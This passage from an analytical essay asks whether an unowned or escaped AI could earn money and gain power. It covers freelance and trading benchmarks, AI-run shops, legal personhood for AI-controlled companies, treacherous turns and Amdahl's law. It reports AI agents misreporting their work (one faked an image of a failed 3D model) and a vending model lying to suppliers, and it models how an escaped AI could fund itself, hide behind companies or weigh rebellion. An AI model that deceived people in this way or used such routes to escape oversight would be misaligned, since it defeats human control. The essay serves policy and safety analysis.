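A model's hourly running cost is harder to find than its price per token, because it depends on how much the model writes in an hour. Google publishes times and costs for 30 Android programming tasks. In the November edition of Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest effort setting took 70.7 hours and cost $1,574.90, or about $22 an hour if it did the tasks one at a time. With $22 in the formula instead of the invented $2, and the price still at $20, the fleet shrinks by about a tenth every month.

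In the September edition from Android Developers, GPT-6 Astra took 7.9 hours and cost $375.70, or about $48 an hour on the same assumption. Astra costs more per hour than Sonnet but gets more done in that time. It solved 28% of the tasks at about $45 per solved task, while Sonnet solved 40% at about $131 each. A buyer cares about the finished job, so p is better understood as the price of whatever the AI completes in an hour. If a client would pay a programmer $200 for one of these tasks (an invented price), both models could do it at a profit, provided someone could pick out the working solutions.

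These costs also include the developer's margin. An AI that escaped with a copy of its own model would pay only for hardware, which could be considerably cheaper. The company that developed the model has the same advantage, so it can undercut anyone who buys access from it.

### Paid work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI could sell its work as a freelancer. It uses 240 projects, drawn from the work of 358 verified Upwork freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The AI gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

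When the index appeared, the best agent passed 2.5% of the time. Less than eight months later, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of this improvement may have come from more generous conditions. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project, while the later ones could spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and had a second agent criticise their work before they handed it in.

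On average, the projects are worth $632.60 and took the professionals 28.9 hours, so the professionals earned about $22 an hour. If the projects that Fable 5 completed were of average value, it would earn about $100 per attempt, with a budget of up to $150 for each. Opus 4.8 would earn about $53 per attempt, with a budget of up to $50. This comparison is rough because many attempts will have cost less than the limit, but half of the projects are worth $200 or less, and the AI may have succeeded mainly at the less valuable ones.

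A freelancer who delivers five unacceptable jobs for every good one will soon have no clients. An AI that accepted only jobs it could do well would make far more, but it would need to know which jobs those are. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators and calibrated it on older models. The judge estimated GPT-5.5's pass rate at 17.9% of the projects, nearly three times the true figure. The agents doing the work also tended to be too optimistic about it. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model it had failed to build properly.

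The AIs also did about as well on projects that took people a long time as on short ones. In minutes, they finished some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at some tasks that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music from a recording. An unowned AI could specialise in the work it does faster than people and charge close to the human price until other sellers did the same.

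The test also leaves out much of what a freelancer does. Scale Labs excluded projects that involve talking to the client, physical work or results that only show up later, and the AI never has to find a client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on this and similar tests to track real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. So even a score of 100% on the test would not show that an AI could support itself as a freelancer.

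### Trading and market capacity

Trading avoids some of these problems, because a trader doesn't need clients or have to convince anyone that its work is good. It needs an account, starting capital, and better predictions than other people's. Trading should therefore be the most likely way for an AI to turn superior intelligence directly into money.

Market capacity limits how much an AI could earn by trading. It is the amount of money a trader can put into a strategy before the trades themselves eliminate the profit. Suppose an AI buys a share it thinks is underpriced. A small order barely moves the price, but a large one pushes it up, so each further share costs more until the shares are no longer underpriced.

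Suppose an AI's trading strategy earns 1% on a very small investment, but every $100 million put in lowers the return by 0.1 percentage points. With $500 million the AI earns 0.5%, or $2.5 million, which is the most it can make. With $1 billion it earns nothing. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a trader with a very good strategy may turn money away.

The best documented real case is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies. The mathematician James Simons founded the firm, which hired scientists instead of Wall Street traders. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports that the fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39% after fees. It made more than $100 billion in trading profits in those years. No other large fund has a comparable record over such a long period.

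The fund did this with a small edge on each trade. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, who later helped run the firm, as saying the firm was right 50.75% of the time. If bets were independent and of equal size, a trader with that edge would need about 42,000 of them to have a 99.9% chance of winning more than half. Medallion could make enough trades for this to work, and an AI presumably could too.

But Renaissance limited the fund's size. It stopped taking new outside investors in 1993, later paid out the remaining ones, and in recent years kept the fund at around $10 billion by distributing the profits. At 66% a year, $10 billion left to grow would become about $1.6 trillion in ten years, while a fund held at $10 billion would earn a total of $66 billion before fees. Renaissance also ran funds for outsiders that held several times as much money, followed slower strategies and did much worse.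 In 2020, according to press reports, Medallion gained 76% while the largest outside fund lost about a fifth of its value.

A much better forecaster than Medallion could make much more money, and it could run many strategies in different markets at once. In the example above, an AI whose predictions were good enough to earn 2% instead of 1% could put in twice as much money and make four times the profit. Studies of real trades usually find that the cost of moving the price rises more slowly than in this example, roughly with the square root of the order's size. In that case, the same improvement in predictions would increase the maximum profit eightfold.

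An AI's trading profits are still limited by what other traders are prepared to lose. Grace makes this point about contests in general, where an AI can beat humans but cannot win more than is at stake. Traders who keep losing to an unknown opponent will trade less, or buy AI of their own. If several firms have equally good AIs, each firm's trades remove the mispricing that the others hoped to exploit, so competition lowers trading profits just as it lowers the price of work.

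Even a very large trading profit is small compared with the world economy. Everything the Medallion fund made in three decades is about a thousandth of what the world now produces in a year. An unowned AI with that much money could easily rent a few thousand servers or hire people, but it would have far too little to buy control of a country's economy.

A poor AI would also take a long time to reach the limit set by market capacity. Starting with $10,000 and earning 66% a year, it would need about 27 years to have $10 billion. Its starting stake therefore limits it at first, and market capacity matters only once it is rich. It would also compete with firms that have already paid for fast exchange connections, expensive data and large computers.

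### Running a business

Several experiments have put AI in charge of a whole business, where it has to decide what to sell as well as do the work. In Vending-Bench 2, the Andon Labs simulation that the price-fixing contest was based on, an AI starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers by email, negotiate prices, keep the machine stocked and pay a daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, some deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The AI's score is the money it has at the end.

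Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year from a vending machine, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The winner of the three-way contest finished with $11,182, a little under a fifth of that, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the $63,000 estimate assumes no AI competitors nearby. Retail Systems calls the winning result a record. The model that achieved it lied to its suppliers and competitors, and real suppliers might have stopped dealing with it.

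In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved from simulation to Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small, real shop in a San Francisco office. Claude managed the stock, prices and customers' orders, and IntuitionLabs reports that it lost money at first because of an ill-judged discount scheme and other errors. Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), reports that the shop had mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic had switched to newer models, but it had also given the AI better records and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

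A similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal* did worse. Reporters talked the AI into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An AI that deals with the public is especially at risk of being talked out of its money, because people can keep trying versions of the same trick until one works, then tell everyone else.

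Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. Over the summer, staff were throwing away unsold pastries, so Mona stopped ordering fresh food. By November, the only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, and people who came in for lunch were leaving, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026). The café had still not made a profit, although Andon Labs had moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model.

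The best accounts come from Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. Andon Labs gave Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude, a budget of $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and chose the stock. Soon after the opening, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna said the shop could be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

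After about five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget remained. Luna had taken in about $20,000 and run up an AI bill of about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Luna works around the clock, so the bill comes to about $5.50 an hour, a quarter of the cost of Sonnet 5.5 on the Android tasks. Sales also came to about $5.50 an hour, so they would just about have paid for the AI if the goods, the rent and the staff had been free. (A reporter for SFGate, whom Slashdot quotes, thought that sales were well behind the AI bill.)

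The shop has probably lost more than the missing $40,000. Rent is $7,500 a month, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, so five months of rent and the AI bill come to $57,500. The budget has fallen by $40,000 and sales were $20,000, so Luna can have spent only about $60,000, which would leave about $2,500 for stock, decoration and wages. Andon Labs must therefore be paying for some of these separately. Luna estimated that the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even, and it has been taking about $130.

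Luna's decisions explain part of this. It charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25, and most of the stock comes from Amazon, where customers can order it themselves. It also let staff arrive late 27 times without a warning. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson approves of Luna's friendliness but says more ruthless models made more money in tests.

The AI bill, about $4,000 a month, is probably less than a human manager would cost in San Francisco. A human could have failed with the same shop, and an AI free to choose its business would be unlikely to choose a gift shop with a three-year lease. So the shop is better evidence about how today's AI makes commercial decisions than about how much a superhuman AI could earn. Grace raises the possibility that even much better commercial decisions would add only some value, because most products already fulfil much of their potential. However,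 she guesses that AI has a lot of room to improve on human performance in general. There may be little left to improve in products such as board games and candles, but that is less convincing for software or medicines.

Human staff also do much of the work of running the shop. One of them told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a coaster and asked him to remove it. Andon Labs has had to step in several times because Luna overlooked employment law. Andon Labs also signed the lease and obtained the permits, and it is the legal employer of everyone who works there.

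## Legal standing: owning property, signing contracts and holding accounts

Luna could choose the stock for its shop and decide whom to hire, but Andon Labs had to sign the lease. An AI cannot be a party to a lease or any other contract because the law does not treat it as a legal person.

Chesterman (2026) writes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems recognise two kinds of person. Humans are natural persons because they are human. Juridical persons are non-human entities, such as companies, that have certain rights and duties because the law grants them. The category is flexible enough to include temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Chesterman thinks that any state could add AI systems to it and that other states would probably recognise the result, but that no state has to do so and none should at present. He considers Saudi Arabia's 2017 grant of "citizenship" to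 a robot called Sophia a publicity stunt.

### What an AI cannot do for itself

An AI without legal standing can still control assets. If it knows the password to an account, it can spend the money there. But the courts won't help it keep what it has. It can't sue a client who refuses to pay, and no judge will order a thief to return its money. Clients also take a risk, because they may have nobody to sue if the AI takes a deposit and disappears.

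If a client refuses to pay for an hour of the AI's time, the AI loses as much money as if it had failed to sell that hour, so an AI with a thin profit margin can afford very few such clients. It could ask for payment in advance, but a client has little reason to trust a seller with no name or address.

An owned AI avoids all this because its acts count as someone else's. Its owner gets the contract and the money, and is responsible for its mistakes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly all US states have adopted, makes contracts valid even when software negotiates them for people. If the software makes a mistake, Chesterman explains, the law treats the software as an extension of its user or of the person or company it acts for, so the mistake binds them as a slip of the pen would.

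Responsibility is less clear when nobody is in charge of the AI. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined user in 2030 who asks an AI to speed up a home internet connection. The AI starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of these systems has used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the copies no longer exist, and no company admits to running the one that approved the connection. Even if investigators find the person the AI was acting for, that person may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. An unowned AI would be an extreme case of this problem, and a court might have to decide whether to blame the developer that lost control of it.

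### Bank accounts

An AI without legal standing would probably have the most difficulty at a bank. US rules that Arbel and colleagues cite require a bank to have procedures for forming a reasonable belief that it knows each customer's true identity. For an individual, it must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number. A company can also hold an account, but the bank generally has to identify at least one human with significant responsibility for managing the company and any human who owns at least a quarter of it.

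Registering a company requires much less. To create a limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware, a founder gives the company's name and the details of an agent who will receive its legal papers. Many states don't ask who owns an LLC, and in 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it. The state may therefore not know who controls a company, although a bank will ask before opening an account.

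Cryptocurrency is a partial exception, because whoever knows the secret key to a wallet can spend what it holds. But exchanges that turn the coins into ordinary money generally have to identify their customers, and the issuers of the main dollar-backed coins can freeze those coins. So an AI may be able to hold some wealth this way, but that wealth will be harder to use than money in a bank.

In August 2026, Patrick McKenzie, who writes about banking and payments, reported an email whose sender claimed to be an AI that had trouble getting paid. Nobody has confirmed the claim, and a human could have written the email as a joke or to start a fraud. The email is at most an anecdote about a problem we would expect from the rules.

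An unowned AI could try to rely on a human who holds an account for it. The law would treat the money as that person's, which would give them great power over the AI. Suppose the AI pays them $5,000 a month and they expect this to last five years. They stand to receive $300,000, so once the account holds more than that, they would gain more by taking it all. The AI could not go to court to get the money back. To prevent the theft, it would have to pay more, keep the balance low or have some other influence over the person. Each additional human it relied on might also report it.

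This makes the lack of legal standing a fairly serious obstacle to an unowned AI that wants to become rich, but a much smaller one to an AI that needs only a few thousand dollars for servers. It also disappears as an obstacle if the human sincerely wants to help. People already give money to causes without expecting any in return, and an AI needs only one reliable supporter to start.

### Companies that software controls

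Controlling a company may give an AI a more secure position than using a helper's bank account. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that software could control an American company under existing law.

Bayern's argument relies on the flexibility of the LLC. Its owners, called members, write an operating agreement that can set almost any rules for how the company makes decisions. The agreement could therefore commit the company to doing whatever a certain program decides. The members could usually amend it later, but Bayern makes the more radical claim that some statutes would let the company continue after its last member had left. Nobody would then have the right to overrule the program, which would effectively own property and make contracts through the company.

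Critics doubt that courts would read the statutes this way. Many of the statutes dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, and the legislators who wrote them presumably did not intend to create companies without people. Bayern defended his view in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). According to Arbel and colleagues, the paper argues that private agreements are enough to put code in control. No court seems to have settled the matter.

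Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted the legal argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. He thought software could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and that it would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest helps most. The software could also use a company's identity to hide that it was software. LoPucki wanted a ban on such companies but doubted any single government could enforce one, because a company can move its registration to a more permissive place and governments often don't know who controls the companies registered with them.

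Bayern and LoPucki disagree more about how worried to be than about the law. For an AI seeking power, much depends on Bayern's radical claim that a company need not always have a member. If it must have one, the AI is only somewhat better off than it would be using a helper's bank account, because the member can change the operating agreement or close the company. If Bayern is right, the AI could keep what the company earns, though it would still have to satisfy a bank that asks for a responsible human.

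An AI would have more trouble openly controlling a corporation than an LLC. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. However, human directors can follow an AI's advice on everything, and outsiders may be unable to tell.

In May 2026, ClawBank announced that Manfred, an AI agent it had made, had formed a company in Ohio. The rules also gave humans a part in the process. Ohio requires a person to sign a company's founding document, and the company must have an agent in the state to receive legal papers. Banks normally ask for a company's tax number, and the US tax authority requires the application for one to name a human as the responsible party. ClawBank's own account may show that an AI can complete the paperwork, but it gives no reason to think that Manfred could have kept the company if ClawBank had wanted to take it back.

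### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

President Javier Milei of Argentina sent the Senate a bill in May 2026 that would create a category of company for businesses run by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Milei promoted it in the *Financial Times* as a law for "non-human corporations", and some reports took the phrase literally. For example, tportal's *Tvrtke bez direktora, zaposlenika i vlasnika?* describes companies that need no human owners, directors or employees.

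The bill itself was more modest and would still require people to be in charge of automated companies. It defines an automated company as one that needs no employees for its ordinary operation, according to Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that a human administrator would have to oversee the company and would remain responsible for supervising any decision left to AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, notes that the company would also need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, told CNA that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers.

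The historian Yuval Noah Harari responded to Milei in the same newspaper on 7 June. He recalled warning the World Economic Forum that governments might make AI models legal persons, and said he had not expected it to happen within four months. According to Letra P's *Javier Milei, las sociedades sin humanos y los peligros que marcan referentes*, he argued that such companies could own assets, hire people, trade internationally and sue. He thought they might create enormous wealth but would also give AIs a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. He added that the threat of prison deters people from breaking the law but would not deter an AI.

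Milei replied that legal personality and limited liability would bring autonomous companies within the law, so the state could tax, supervise and punish them, and even shut them down. He said this was a long way from starting the doomsday of the *Terminator* films.

Harari's point about prison applies to every company, since nobody can imprison a company. The law deters companies partly with fines, which would work on an AI-run company if the AI needed the money. It also deters them by punishing the people who run them, but this works less well when those people did not make the decision. Pablo Serdán, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told Pessarini that it would be difficult to blame a human for an algorithm's act even if the human's name was on the register. Article 14 of the bill makes the company answer for damage "with its assets", in Letra P's account, but doesn't specify who controls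 the assets or who would face criminal charges.

Emiliano Kargieman, a technology executive whose academic proposal inspired the bill, had suggested more protection, including supervisory bodies, insurance, a committee of humans who would share liability, and an off switch. A critic whom Pessarini interviewed complained that the bill specified none of these.

Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reports that a Senate committee took the bill up again in August after a pause. Later that month, the government decided to amend it, mainly in the part on automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), so the final version may treat human administrators differently. The bill was still in committee in late September. There is no sign that it came to a vote before the ordinary session of Congress ended on 30 November. Perfil's *Vandalismo rural y bullying* reports that electoral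 reform and a law on gambling addiction dominated the last Senate sitting. Bills left over from the ordinary session can pass before the end of the year only if the president puts them on the agenda of an extraordinary session.

### Delaware and the states that refuse

Delaware's proposal goes further in one respect, because the law would explicitly allow an AI agent to run a company's daily affairs. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, set out the proposal in July 2026. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) explains that the "artificial intelligence company" could hold and sell property, take on obligations and go to court in its own name. It would have a single member, either a human or another company, and would operate in a sandbox, a supervised trial with special rules.

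Stan points out that one of the two people who wrote the plan would supervise the scheme, while the other runs the firm building it. Nay and a co-author had argued in *Science* in 2023 that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI from running a company. If they are right, the proposal would mainly put a power AIs already have under supervision, rather than give them a new one. More than a million businesses have registered in Delaware, so other states might well copy a version that worked.

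Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws prevent an AI from owning a house in its own name, but they don't obviously affect an LLC that follows an AI's instructions, because the LLC is the legal person and only uses the AI to make decisions.

A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would close more of that gap. It would deny AI personhood and property ownership, and would also forbid an AI to serve as a company's officer, director or manager. The ban on serving in those roles would be much harder to enforce than a ban on owning property because, as noted above, a human manager can do whatever an AI suggests.

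### Using property to steer an AI

The measures in Idaho and Utah are based on the assumption that legal standing would make AI more dangerous or would be wrong in itself. The law professors Arbel and Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that limited legal standing would make AI easier to govern. Their argument begins with what they call the resource constraint thesis.

AI agents need resources, above all compute, to achieve their goals. Nick Bostrom and others have argued that AI might be dangerous because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources. Arbel and colleagues argue that this need also gives whoever can take the resources away leverage over the agent. This leverage works as long as the AI recognises that it will achieve less of its goal if it loses its money, even if it doesn't fear punishment or want to survive.

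Courts cannot currently use this leverage directly, because an AI owns no property for them to take. The proposed remedy, the algorithmic corporation (A-corp), would work as follows.

1. A human creates the A-corp and a public register records them as its owner. The A-corp can own property, make contracts and go to court.
2. The owner gives a secret digital key to an AI manager. Whatever the manager signs with the key is legally the A-corp's act.
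3. The manager can give other AIs more limited permissions, for example to read the network settings but not change them, or to spend up to $100.
4. Anyone who deals with the A-corp checks its signature against the register, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine.
5. If the A-corp causes harm, the victim can sue it. The A-corp then has less money and compute for whatever its managers are trying to achieve.

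With the register, investigators could trace an AI's acts to a human, a link that Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. In the home network case, they could follow the permissions back to one A-corp and its owner. But the owner may have done nothing wrong and may have had no practical way to prevent the harm. The law would then need to influence the AI itself, which requires identifying which collection of copies, programs and models counts as one agent. Arbel and colleagues call this thick identity.

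They expect the A-corps, rather than the courts, to work that out, because a manager that gives full control to an AI with different goals may lose everything the company has. In their example, a manager whose task is to book a flight to Istanbul should hesitate before giving the company's money to a copy whose task is to book one to Copenhagen. (The section on coordination covers whether copies would trust one another.) It might let the copy arrange only a car to the airport, and allow it more if that went well. Managers that judge badly will waste their companies' assets until they can no longer buy compute. Over time, most surviving A-corps should each have managers that want roughly the same things, so a fine would fall on the AIs that made the decision.

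The scheme would also hinder an AI that escaped. Arbel and colleagues compare a stolen model file to DNA in a test tube, since it does nothing until someone runs it. Sellers of compute would prefer a customer they could sue to one with no legal existence. Arbel and colleagues don't think this preference is enough by itself, because some sellers would rather not know who their customers are. They would therefore eventually require AIs that act in public to register and businesses to check the registration, and perhaps make businesses that don't check share the liability.

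### How strong the leverage would be

A fine can deter an A-corp only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose an A-corp has $100,000 and a 50% chance of being caught if it commits a fraud. It would lose at most $50,000 on average, so it would profit from a fraud that brings in $60,000 if it can spend the money before anyone finds out. An A-corp with $1 million could lose up to $500,000 on average, so a large enough fine would give it good reason not to commit the fraud. Fines are therefore least effective against a company that owns almost nothing, such as one created for a single crime.

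Chesterman similarly worries about making AI systems legal persons. If a self-driving car were a person, its manufacturer could tell victims to claim against the car, which owns nothing. He would prefer to make companies trace what their AIs do, supervise them strictly and have money or insurance available for any harm. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose no more than they invested. They answer that courts can already pursue the owners of companies that have too little capital or that exist to hide a fraud, and they are open to stricter liability if that isn't enough. A minimum capital requirement that rises with the risk would deal with much of the problem, though it would also keep out some harmless small businesses.

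A more awkward problem is that the A-corp's human owner indirectly owns its property. Arbel and colleagues admit in a footnote that an owner might take all the money as dividends and close the company. The AI would then have little reason to protect assets it could never use for its own goals. They suggest that a sensible owner might let a successful AI spend some of the money on those goals, as a kind of salary. This would make fines more effective, but the owner would also be giving the AI resources because its goals differ from the owner's.

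An AI whose only goal is to run its owner's business well needs no salary, and it will avoid fines because they hurt the business. The leverage therefore works most simply on AIs that already want roughly what their owners want, but Arbel and colleagues intend their scheme to cover other AIs too.

Roman law let a slave manage a fund called the *peculium*, which legally belonged to the master. Chesterman notes that some scholars see it as a model for AI. The slave could trade with the fund, and people who dealt with him could generally claim against the master up to its value. The master could take the fund back. This arrangement made slaves more useful in business without making them legally independent. The comparison is uncomfortable, though, and a slave who misbehaved faced far worse than losing the fund.

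LoPucki's objection, that companies will move to wherever the rules are weakest, also applies to A-corps. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries can control access to things every AI business needs, such as American customers and compute. Their reply seems right for a business that sells to the American public, but less convincing for an AI that needs only compute, if any country with large data centres declines to restrict access to them.

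### Treacherous turns

The objection most relevant to a superhuman AI is that it could behave well until it was strong enough to ignore the law, which writers on AI safety call a treacherous turn. An A-corp might even help it prepare by letting it build up money it could not otherwise have collected.

Arbel and colleagues answer that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions, would seek resources even without A-corps, but in places that are harder to watch. A-corps would give it a lawful way to pursue its goals, so it would have more to lose by rebelling. Other A-corps would also lose something if the legal system collapsed and might help stop a rebel. Arbel and colleagues add that the methods A-corps develop for monitoring their own AIs could be useful to humans. They don't claim that these effects would solve the whole problem.

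Owning property could make an AI more or less likely to rebel, because it makes peace more valuable to the AI but may also improve a rebellion's chance of success. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an AI values complete control of the world at 1,000, a peaceful existence without property at 10, and a failed rebellion at 0. It gains by rebelling if its chance of success is above 1%. If owning an A-corp's worth of resources raises the value of peace to 100, that chance must be above 10%. If the resources also raise its chance of success from 0.5% to 5%, the AI stays peaceful with or without them. If they raise it from 0.5% to 15%, the AI gains by rebelling only when it has them.

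Legal standing is safest while the AI's property is worth a lot to it but would be of little use in a fight for control. That probably describes a shop or a translation business better than a company that owns data centres or makes weapons. A government that adopted A-corps could therefore license some kinds of property and not others. Arbel and colleagues mention bans on AI in critical sectors and limits on a company's size that depend on its record.

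The reply about other A-corps is weaker. It assumes that they have different interests from the rebel's and are strong enough to matter, and neither would be certain if most of them used the same model. Arbel and colleagues seem aware of this, since they suggest that voters might require developers to train their models differently.

### AI oligarchy

Another objection is that AIs could come to own much of the economy without breaking any law. Arbel and colleagues reply that if AI does most of the work, the profits have to go to someone, and without A-corps they may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who have lost their jobs or to everyone. A high tax might also discourage AIs less than it discourages people, who may give up some work for leisure.

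As long as people own the A-corps, the wealth is legally theirs. The danger is then closer to ordinary inequality than to rule by machines, though the inequality could still be very great.

Arbel and colleagues rely on politics to deal with other losses of human power, because people would keep the vote and could pass stricter laws. This is their least satisfying reply, because the people who worry about AIs gradually taking over expect economic power to turn into political power, and companies already lobby governments. The US Supreme Court decided in *Citizens United* (2010) that corporations have a right to spend money on political speech in elections. A-corps might claim the same right unless the law that created them ruled it out, and such a law would be easier to pass before they became rich.

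### Who can close the company

Legal standing could make an AI stronger or easier to govern, depending mostly on what the AI would have without it. An owned AI can already use its owner's accounts and contracts. Putting it in a registered company would add little to its power and would help a court find out who was responsible for it.

An unowned AI has much more to gain from legal standing. If it had its own company, it could enforce its contracts and stop depending on a human who could empty its account. The company would also give the authorities something to find and confiscate, but even if a court issued an order within a day, the AI could already have moved its money in seconds. On balance, legal standing would probably strengthen such an AI more than it would restrain it, and a more capable AI would gain a greater advantage.

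The A-corp avoids this case by requiring a human owner. Similarly, Delaware's proposal requires a member, and the July version of Argentina's bill required an administrator. How much these requirements help depends on whether those people pay attention. An owner who understands the business and can close it has real power over the AI, but one who lives on the dividends and signs whatever the AI sends has much less reason to use the same legal powers.

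## Time: what faster thinking can and cannot speed up

An AI that can move its money in seconds may still have to wait weeks for a court or a delivery. Most projects that would make an agent more powerful involve both thinking and waiting, and a faster mind shortens only the thinking. The larger the share of time spent waiting, the less an AI gains from its speed.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a calculation that they can share. The same reasoning applies to any project in which one part can go faster and another can't. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's duration and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

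1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. The term 1 − p is the waiting, which stays as it was, and p/s is what remains of the thinking. However large s gets, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

Amodei's definition of powerful AI puts s between roughly 10 and 100. The formula then gives these speed-ups for the whole project:

| Share of thinking, p | s = 10 | s = 50 | s = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
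| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 34 | 50 | 100 |

If a project takes a human 100 days, 80 of thinking and 20 of waiting, an AI that thinks at 50 times human speed would finish the thinking in 1.6 days and the project in 21.6. Doubling the AI's speed would save less than another day, while halving the waits would save ten. A very fast AI therefore has good reason to use its intelligence to shorten waits.

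The formula assumes that nobody thinks during the waits. But people often do, for example when a biologist writes a paper while her cell cultures grow, and speeding up that thinking saves no time. So p should include only the thinking that the rest of the work has to wait for, which may take much less time than people spend at their desks.

Amdahl's law limits how soon one project finishes, but not how many can run at once. In the example above, the AI thinks for 1.6 days out of 21.6, so it could do the thinking for 13 such projects in that time. Each would finish only 4.6 times as fast as a human's, but the AI would complete 50 times as many projects as a person who also filled every wait with other work. This is a great help to an AI that wants many small gains, such as fees from many clients, but less help to one that needs a particular factory or court ruling.

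### Where the waits come from

A serial bottleneck is a step that an agent has to wait for and cannot shorten by thinking more or faster. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics.

Some of these limits cap what faster thinking can achieve. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The other limits mostly cause delays.

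Experiments in biology are the clearest example of what faster thinking cannot speed up. Cells take time to grow, so an experiment on them can take days or weeks. Experiments on animals can take months, and on humans years. Many also have to be done in order, because each result determines what to try next. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within about two days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it eleven months later. An AI that designed the same vaccine in a second would have saved about two days. Amodei thinks regulators could arguably have approved the Covid vaccines in about two months, but they would have needed a different procedure to do so, however clever the vaccines' designers were.

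Amodei nevertheless guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. Under Amdahl's law, which he doesn't use himself, a tenfold gain from AI that thinks 50 times faster corresponds to a p of about 0.92. That is high for a field with so much waiting, and it depends on his view that a few ingenious discoveries drive most of the progress.

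Construction is slow partly because materials and machines have to arrive and workers have to fit them together. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. But construction time varies a lot with method and budget. The AI company xAI says it set up the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, in a disused factory in Memphis. Shipping times vary less. A container ship takes two to three weeks to cross the Pacific, and the main way to save time is to pay much more for air freight.

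The law sets fixed waiting periods for some procedures. A defendant in a US federal court normally has 21 days to answer a lawsuit, and companies planning a large merger normally have to give the competition authorities 30 days to review it. A better lawyer may avoid the lawsuit altogether, but can't shorten the 21 days.

Human decisions take time even without formal rules. An official who answers email once a day needs ten days for ten rounds of negotiation, even if the AI replies within a second. An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a human could instead spend the equivalent of 50 days preparing each reply, which may get it a better deal.

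Trust takes longer still, because it rests partly on a record of good behaviour. A bank that asks a business for two years of accounts won't accept two weeks of busy trading instead. Copying an AI can build that record somewhat faster, because the public learns a lot about a model's ordinary behaviour when a million people use it for a day. But that use doesn't show how the model would behave in a war, or once it had a real chance to take control.

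An AI would have to wait for cells to grow, but it could ignore the waits that rules impose. Amodei's list describes what would slow down an aligned AI, one that wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to save time. An AI that wanted power at people's expense might test a drug without approval or build without a permit, and rules would slow it down only as far as people enforced them.

### Slow adoption

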